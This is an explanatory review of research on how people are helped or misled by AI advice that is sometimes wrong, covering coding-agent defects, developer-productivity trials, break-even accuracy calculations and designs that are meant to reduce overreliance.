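The mistake may be easier to make when developers move from writing code to checking it. In the study *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), writing code by hand made up 99.3% of implementation activity without AI and 48.2% with it. People with AI got through the earlier stages faster and had more time for verification and debugging. Of the 16 who had AI write the code, 11 spent the verification stage reading it to check its quality and whether it followed their intended approach. A developer who remembers how quickly the code appeared may give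 too little weight to the time spent on it afterwards.

Checking also takes mental effort. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI increased developers' workload when they were trying to understand code, regardless of the code's length or their experience. The researchers' explanation is that developers still have to understand the code, but also have to manage the AI and compare its output with their own understanding. They add that AI assistants are designed to feel easy to use. That could help explain why some developers in the trial said working with AI took less effort, although the two studies involved different tasks.

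### How often did AI help?

Lijo reanalysed the trial's public data and found that the size of the slowdown depends on the averaging method. The 19% figure comes from comparing times in percentage terms, so a 20% delay counts equally on a short issue and a long one. Comparing total hours instead gives 24%, because times varied more with AI and very long issues add a lot to the total. Both figures adjust for the issues assigned to AI being slightly harder by chance. Without that adjustment, the total-hours figure is 34%.

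Because the study had only 16 developers, the result is also sensitive to the statistical method. Lijo used a method designed for small samples and got a confidence interval from 0.2% faster to 41.6% slower, which just includes no effect.

Neither average shows how often AI helped, because each issue was done only once. Suppose two issues took 60 and 120 minutes with AI, and two similar ones took 50 and 110 without it. On average, AI added ten minutes. It may have added ten minutes to each issue. Or the 60-minute issue might have taken 110 minutes without AI and the 120-minute issue only 50, in which case AI saved 50 minutes on the first and added 70 to the second.

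Lijo calculates that AI may have helped on between 3% and 82% of the issues. If the true share is near the top of that range, the slowdown would have to come from a few issues on which AI added a great deal of time. Long, failed attempts to repair AI code could produce that pattern, but the data can't show whether they did.

### A second trial with newer tools

METR (2026) began another experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, including ten from the first trial. By then, more developers were using coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, which can edit files and run programs on their own.

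| Developers | Tools | Time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 who returned | Late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | Late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saved time, but neither rules out no saving. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by more than these figures suggest. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to save the most time.

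METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Those who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken. Some developers said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, so the times may not be for work of equal quality. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change since early 2025, and it is redesigning the study.

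Like the first trial, this one varied only access to AI, so if the newer tools did save time, the figures can't show whether they made fewer errors, made errors that were easier to fix, or saved enough time elsewhere to make up for the time spent fixing errors.

### Wrong code suggestions compared with none

Researchers have tested wrong suggestions more directly in automated program repair, where software proposes patches, or code changes meant to fix a bug. *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024) compared developers who had only a program's tests with developers who also had a correct or a deceptive patch. Across 160 debugging sessions, deceptive patches cut the odds of fixing the bug by 65%, while correct ones raised the odds by 14,000% and made debugging faster.

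Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so the loss in percentage points depends on how often people succeed with only the tests. If half of them do, the odds are 1 to 1, and a 65% cut lowers them to 0.35 to 1. The success rate then falls to about 26%, a loss of 24 points. If 80% succeed, the rate falls to about 58%, a loss of 22 points. The correct patches raised the odds 141-fold, which would lift a 50% success rate to about 99%.

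These are illustrations, since the paper's abstract gives only the changes in odds, but they show that a wrong patch can leave a developer worse off than no patch. Eladawy and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and experienced developers in how the patches affected them.

Developers may not benefit from several suggested fixes when only one is correct. For *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019), Cambronero, Shen and colleagues asked two groups of developers to fix bugs in C programs. Both groups knew which line was faulty, and one group also received five possible patches, only one of which was correct. The group with patches produced no more correct fixes and was no faster. The researchers observed that developers concentrated on understanding the bug and how the patches related to the original code. Much of that work is needed even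 without patches, and developers with five patches also have to work out which one is correct.

Wrong patches can sometimes be useful, however. *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (2020) describes a test in which some debugging tasks came with no correct patch. On one of these tasks, the eight wrong patches contained partly correct code. The researchers concluded that such patches can still help developers if they change the right part of the program, but that low-quality ones may mislead them. This difference would be lost in a study that labels every patch only as right or wrong.

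### From checking the code to fixing it

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, examined how people overlook a coding agent's mistakes. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python programming tasks. For two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. For two others, it wrote obviously faulty code that failed the automatic checks. For the remaining two, it wrote code that was wrong but passed the checks, which the paper calls a *silent defect*. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing in the code, they could read and edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

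One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a nonzero balance, but they would still have to realise it was wrong and correct the code.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results:

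| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Tasks that failed at this point |
|---|---|---|
| The code passed the required checks | 71 | 6 |
| The participant checked further | 65 | 23 |
| The further check addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 | 4 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 | – |

Participants fixed two more defects by reading and editing the code, so they fixed 28 of the 71 (39%) and handed in the other 43. In only six of these 43 cases did they rely on the required checks alone. In 23, they checked further but too generally, for example by asking the agent to check its own code. In another five, they had evidence of the defect but did not realise what it meant.

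Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This pattern is consistent with people accepting errors quickly and taking longer to reject them. But it doesn't show that more time would have led people to catch more defects, because repairing a defect also takes time. The experiment also had no unaided group, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy or time participants lost because of the defects.

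Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was right. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't.

Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. As in the mammography experiment, these figures don't show whether experience reduces the loss. Experience with AI agents was not linked to success.

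Participants did two rounds of three tasks and saw the first-round results before starting the second. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They checked beyond the required tests about 91% of the time in both rounds, but recognised more of the defects in the second. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

An obvious failure may also make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task where the agent's code had failed the checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall, participants caught silent defects about equally often before and after the obvious failure (39% and 40%). Dissanayake and colleagues therefore regard the effect as suggestive.

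## When AI help still pays, and what reduces the loss

An AI tool that sometimes gives wrong advice can still leave people better off, because its right advice may help more than its wrong advice hurts. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, right advice raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.3. With equal amounts of each, people gained about 5 points. If the chatbot had been wrong nine times out of ten, they would have lost about 10.

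### The break-even share of right answers

Suppose an AI is right on a share *p* of the questions. Having it then changes people's average accuracy by:

*change in accuracy = p × gain from right advice − (1 − p) × loss from wrong advice*

Setting the change to zero gives the share of right answers at which people do equally well with and without the AI:

*break-even share = loss ÷ (gain + loss)*

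For Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the break-even accuracy is 14.3 ÷ (25.2 + 14.3), or about 36%. A chatbot that was wrong on almost two-thirds of the puzzles would have done no harm on average, provided people still treated its answers the same way.

The figure is this low mainly because people did badly on the puzzles by themselves. People who copy some of the AI's answers but can't tell the right ones from the wrong ones gain only if the AI is more accurate than they are. Their break-even share therefore equals the unaided baseline, here 45.8%, however often they copy. Shaw and Nave's participants did better than that because they could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

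Consulting the chatbot more often would have increased both the gain and the loss. If everyone had opened it for every puzzle and reacted like the people who did open it, right advice would have raised accuracy by about 47 points and wrong advice would have lowered it by about 31. The break-even share of right advice would be about 40%, close to 36%, but being above or below it would affect accuracy nearly twice as much.

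When a person consults the AI can matter more than how often. Suppose a person gets 90% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones right, and an AI gets 60% of both. With equal numbers of each, the person scores 55% alone, 60% by always copying the AI, and 75% by copying it only on the hard ones. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspect that this strategy partly explains an earlier result, in which people conversing with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. When they reanalysed the data, they found that participants were less likely to answer factual questions correctly if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. The participants may have done better by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, without being good at spotting its mistakes.

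People who already do a task well have little to gain from AI. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked online participants to act as clinicians and classify 60 pictures of tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI labelled 50 samples correctly and mislabelled the ten that had 60% dark cells and 40% light ones.

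In their third experiment, the unaided group classified about 97% of all samples correctly. On the ten samples the AI got wrong, this group made errors 4% of the time, compared with 35% for people who had the AI and no warning about its mistakes, a loss of 31 points. On the other 50 samples, the AI reduced errors from about 3% to just under 1%, a gain of about 2 points. For the gains to offset the losses, the AI would have had to be right about 93% of the time. It was right 83% of the time, and people who had it were about 3 points less accurate overall than the unaided group.

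The table applies the formula to four experiments with an unaided group.

| Experiment | Unaided accuracy | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice | Break-even share | Share the AI got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | 46% | 25 points | 14 points | 36% | 50% |
| Shi and colleagues, Sonnet's candidates | 63% | 7 points | 16 points | 69% | 65% |
| Skitka and colleagues, flight task | 84% | 13 points | 52 points | 80% | 88% |
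| Vicente and Matute, Experiment 3, no warning | 97% | 2 points | 31 points | 93% | 83% |

In all four, the break-even share is within ten points of people's unaided accuracy. This suggests, as a rough rule, that an AI helps people if it is at least about as accurate as they are. The rule is rough because the calculation assumes the gain and the loss stay the same when the AI's accuracy changes, and because an AI's mistakes may fall on questions that are unusually hard or easy for people.

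The formula also treats every answer as equally important. If a lost right answer does *w* times as much harm as a gained one does good, the break-even share becomes:

*break-even share = (w × loss) ÷ (gain + w × loss)*

With *w* equal to 5, the figure for Shaw and Nave's experiment rises from 36% to 74%. This may better fit a doctor whose misdiagnosis does lasting damage. Neither calculation includes the time the AI saves or adds.

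### Older estimates for automated aids

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon reviewed experiments on imperfect automated aids and estimated that an aid is worse than no aid if it is right less than about 70% of the time.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, describe how Wickens and Dixon chose their experiments. Each experiment had to compare people using an imperfect aid with people who had none, and report enough detail to calculate how often the aid was right. Participants also had to know the aid could fail and have access to all the information it used. This last condition rules out tasks like the film questions, where people had only the AI's answer and their own memory.

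Rein and colleagues tested the estimate for the US Federal Aviation Administration with a statistical analysis of 12 studies. They put the crossover at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%. The studies support the idea of a crossover much better than they support any particular number. Even the upper end of that interval is well below the 93% for Vicente and Matute's easy task.

How often an aid is right can also depend on what counts as an answer. Rein and colleagues wanted to assess a tool that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. Most pairs of aircraft never come close, and the tool is right each time it stays silent about them. The tool's reliability was above the whole confidence interval for the crossover when the researchers counted a large number of these silences, and below the interval when they counted none. They concluded that a silence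 should count only if it gives the controller useful information.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* estimates that an aid becomes worse than no aid when its reliability falls below around 75%. It warns that people may keep relying on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

### People with AI compared with the AI alone

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. They found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

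But the better of the two, the person alone or the AI alone, is often the AI. Suppose people are right 60% of the time alone, the AI 80%, and people with the AI 70%. The AI has improved people's accuracy by 10 points, but by the review's measure this is a 10-point loss. That measure suits an organisation deciding whether to keep a human reviewer, but a person deciding whether to open a chatbot needs the comparison with working unaided.

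Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. This may be because people take some of the AI's advice but can't reliably tell when it is wrong. They can still gain accuracy by deferring to a weaker AI on questions it gets right, but when they overrule a stronger AI, they usually lose a right answer.

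According to Recchia and colleagues' summary of the review, combining people with AI tended to worsen performance on decisions and improve it on creating content, and the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. All the studies appeared before 2024, so most tested systems much weaker than today's.

### Do people catch fewer errors when errors are rare?

As AI improves, people encounter fewer of its mistakes and may stop looking for them. Psychologists have found a similar effect in visual search, where people miss a larger share of targets, such as weapons in luggage X-rays, when targets are rare.

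Even a perfectly rational checker should miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. In Lijo's example of optimal checking, a person misses about 3% of the errors when 30% of drafts contain one, and 85% when 1% do.

Vicente and Matute's experiments give some evidence that people become less careful as they get used to an AI. The AI's first ten recommendations were always right. Among participants who had received no warning, errors on the samples it mislabelled then rose between the first and second halves of the AI-assisted phase. In the third experiment, 81% of these participants said they had noticed mistakes, and on average they estimated the AI's error rate at 19%, close to the true 17%. The AI's error rate was the same for everyone, so the experiments can't show whether rarer errors are harder to catch.

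In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that failed on one, three or five of ten diagrams, then asked how much they would pay to use it for a chance to win 50 cents. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

If participants had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, it would have been worth 45, 35 or 25 cents to them, depending on that rate. They lowered their bids by only 6 cents when this value fell by 20, and they undervalued the most reliable tool the most. The comparison is approximate because participants wrote their own prompts, which partly determined whether the tool succeeded. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool, not the ability to spot its errors.

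A more accurate AI can still be an improvement if people catch a smaller share of its errors. If the error rate falls from 10% to 1% and the share of errors that people miss doubles from 40% to 80%, missed errors still fall from 4 to 0.8 per hundred answers. Wrong advice also can't lower accuracy by more than people's accuracy without AI. On Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the loss could therefore rise from 14.3 points to 45.8 at most. Even with that loss, and with right advice helping no more than before, the AI would break even if it were right about 65% of the time.

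### Answering first and other ways to make people think

Overreliance may come from a habit of accepting advice without thinking about it, so designers have tried to interrupt the habit. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three *cognitive forcing functions*, which are features meant to make people reason at the moment of decision:

- People answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
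- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.

The researchers analysed data from 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. For comparison, some participants had no AI, and others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with the AI's confidence. Each participant tried two of the designs.

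The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The middle column is calculated from the other two.

| Design | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

The forcing designs cut the loss from wrong advice from 41 points to 22, but people without AI still did far better on those questions. When the advice was right, accuracy was about 5 points lower with the forcing designs than when the suggestion appeared immediately. Right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so this drop offset most of the gain, and overall accuracy was almost the same.

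The forcing designs would matter more if the AI were less reliable or if mistakes made after bad advice were especially serious. To break even with no AI, about 56% of the AI's suggestions must be correct when they appear immediately, compared with 45% under the forcing designs. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same gains and losses would make the forcing designs slightly worse overall than showing suggestions immediately.

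People picked the right ingredient 56% or 57% of the time with the AI's help, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had always copied it. They did better with the AI than alone but worse than the AI by itself, as in many of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering before seeing the AI's advice works better than the other two. Answering first is also the only one of the three that can't save any time compared with working alone. It therefore makes more sense for a radiologist who would read the scan anyway than for someone who uses a chatbot to work faster.

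Asking for the suggestion adds only a click, and people who don't need the suggestion can skip it. The 30-second wait adds six and a half minutes to a set of 13 questions, though people can use that time to think. Buçinca and colleagues did not measure completion time.

One study reports that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. This finding rests on correlations between individual ratings and performance. On average, people found the forcing designs more complex but did not rate them significantly lower for trust or preference.

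The researchers also conclude that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. This held for the complete answer, which included choosing the best replacement. But when the AI was wrong, both groups improved about equally at picking the ingredient to remove, which was the step where the AI made its mistakes. Those who enjoy such thinking improved from 8% to 29%, and the others from 9% to 26%.

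### Giving a reason for each decision

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, asked students on a data science course to write a short proposal, then gave each of them eight suggested revisions from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Four suggestions were sound. The other four had planted flaws: a made-up theory with false references, an irrelevant data source, a faulty interpretation of possible results, and a structure unsuited to a proposal. The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and another 64 to do so and write a reason for each decision.

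Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%, a difference that could be chance. On the measure Berger and colleagues used for the ability to tell good advice from bad, they scored about 1.3, compared with about 0.5 for the others. Pay and feedback produced a similar improvement on Shaw and Nave's puzzles. The students had to give a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, so they couldn't avoid the writing by rejecting everything.

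The reasons students gave were often superficial. Those who accepted flawed suggestions wrote comments such as "worth adding" or "extra evidence always nice", without asking whether the evidence was real. Students who rejected the faulty interpretation had usually seen what was wrong with it, but those who rejected the irrelevant data or the unsuitable structure often just called the change unnecessary. Requiring reasons may have worked partly by slowing students down.

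Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median time for the eight decisions was 297 seconds when they had to write reasons and 121 seconds when they did not, a difference of about three minutes. Students who had to write reasons accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion on average. The requirement therefore saves time overall if a bad revision takes more than about three minutes to correct later. This is a rough estimate, because students decided for themselves whether to accept everything. The experiment also had no group without AI suggestions, so we can't tell whether the remaining flawed revisions left students worse off than they would have been on their own.

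### Warnings and instructions to distrust

A warning that AI-generated content can include mistakes is easy to add, and many chatbots already display one. All the students in Tao and colleagues' experiment saw such a warning, yet those who didn't have to give reasons still accepted about two-thirds of the flawed suggestions. The rate might have been higher without the warning, but the experiment had no group that worked without it.

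Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments with the tissue samples. In the first, 175 students were told either that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, that it was right 80% of the time, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second and third, some participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

| Experiment | Information about the AI | Errors on samples the AI mislabelled |
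|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% |
| 2 | None | about 30% |
| 2 | General warning | about 17% |
| 3 | None | 35% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% |
| 3 | No AI | 4% |

The general warning nearly halved the errors in the second experiment but made little difference in the third, which used the same task. Even where warnings worked best, people probably still made more errors than they would have without AI, judging by the unaided group in the third experiment.

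Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the risk of error over the AI's accuracy. The averages in the first experiment are consistent with this, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not statistically significant. The results support telling people the error rate more strongly than they support any particular wording.

The warnings did not noticeably reduce people's accuracy when the AI was right. But people hardly needed the AI on this task, so they could ignore it without becoming less accurate. On a harder task, a warning that made people reject more advice could easily lead them to get some questions wrong that the AI had answered correctly.

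Wrong advice also affected people after the AI was gone. In the third experiment, all participants finished with 25 samples without AI. On the type that the AI had mislabelled, those who had never had the AI made errors 6% of the time, compared with 15% for those who had used it with a warning and 24% for those who had used it without one. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced this after-effect, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that never had AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence that the warning helped is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Because of the after-effect, experiments that stop when the AI is switched off may underestimate the loss.

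Telling people to be sceptical has worked even less well. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) gave people AI advice on classifying images and made the advice worse during part of the experiment. They asked some participants to remain sceptical and review every piece of advice. According to a summary by TRR 318, the research programme the study belongs to, this instruction hardly changed how people used the advice, and those who received it tended to perform worse than those who didn't.

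Participants noticed the growing number of mistakes, and their trust fell. It did not fully recover when the advice improved again. People who have seen a run of errors may therefore keep rejecting good advice after the AI has become reliable.

### Higher stakes

People might check AI advice more carefully if they had something to lose. Small payments had mixed effects on the loss from wrong advice in experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) instead had participants start with a possible bonus and lose part of it for each mistake.

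The participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They answered, saw an AI's prediction and answered again. One group expected a fixed payment. The other expected each mistake to take 80 cents from a $2 bonus on half of the reviews, and 10 cents from a $1 bonus on the rest. The analysis covered 85 people.

In Haduong and Smith's study, people with 80 cents at stake were more likely than people on fixed pay to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, but no better at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong. People with only 10 cents at stake were worse at keeping a right answer than those on fixed pay. Haduong and Smith conclude that pressure makes people use AI advice more appropriately, but their finding that people resisted bad advice better under high stakes comes from a comparison with low stakes, not with fixed pay. Overall accuracy was 48% with fixed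 pay and 49% with the bonus at risk.

The task may explain why pressure had so little effect. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, so the participants evidently could not tell which reviews were fake, and trying harder could not help them recognize which advice to reject.

People spent an average of 69 seconds considering the advice when the stakes were high and 63 seconds when they were low. When the advice was wrong, they spent an average of 67 seconds at high stakes and 56 at low stakes. The times varied so much between people that these differences could be due to chance.

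A second experiment, with 76 people, also highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. Pressure no longer made people significantly more likely to accept right advice, and people with little at stake were again worse at resisting wrong advice than those on fixed pay. The highlighting often marked words such as "is", which don't help a reader judge whether a review is fake.

### Answers that are easier to check

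If people accept wrong answers because checking is too much work, a designer can make checking easier instead of urging them to check more. Lijo's model predicts that people would then miss fewer errors.

In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI, using mazes for which an AI suggested the exit. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. A highlighted route, for example, takes much less effort to follow than the maze takes to solve. Fok and Weld have argued more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. That would explain the poor results of highlighting words in hotel reviews, since the highlights show what influenced the AI but not whether it was right.

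This remedy could also save time, unlike the ones that make people stop and think, because a person who can confirm a right answer in a few seconds has less reason to reject it or redo the work. But many questions have no equivalent of the highlighted route. The film questions, for example, would have needed a clip of the relevant scene.

Another way to expose a weak answer is to show the case against it. Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with two possible answers, with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, and then everyone could talk to it freely. Reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage. As with the forcing designs,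 it may have lowered accuracy when the model was right. Reading a second argument also takes time on every question, including the three-quarters that the model answered correctly.

In the second study, participants could look things up online to check the model's long answers, and some also received guidance from the model on how to check them. The guidance gave no overall advantage. After looking things up, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.
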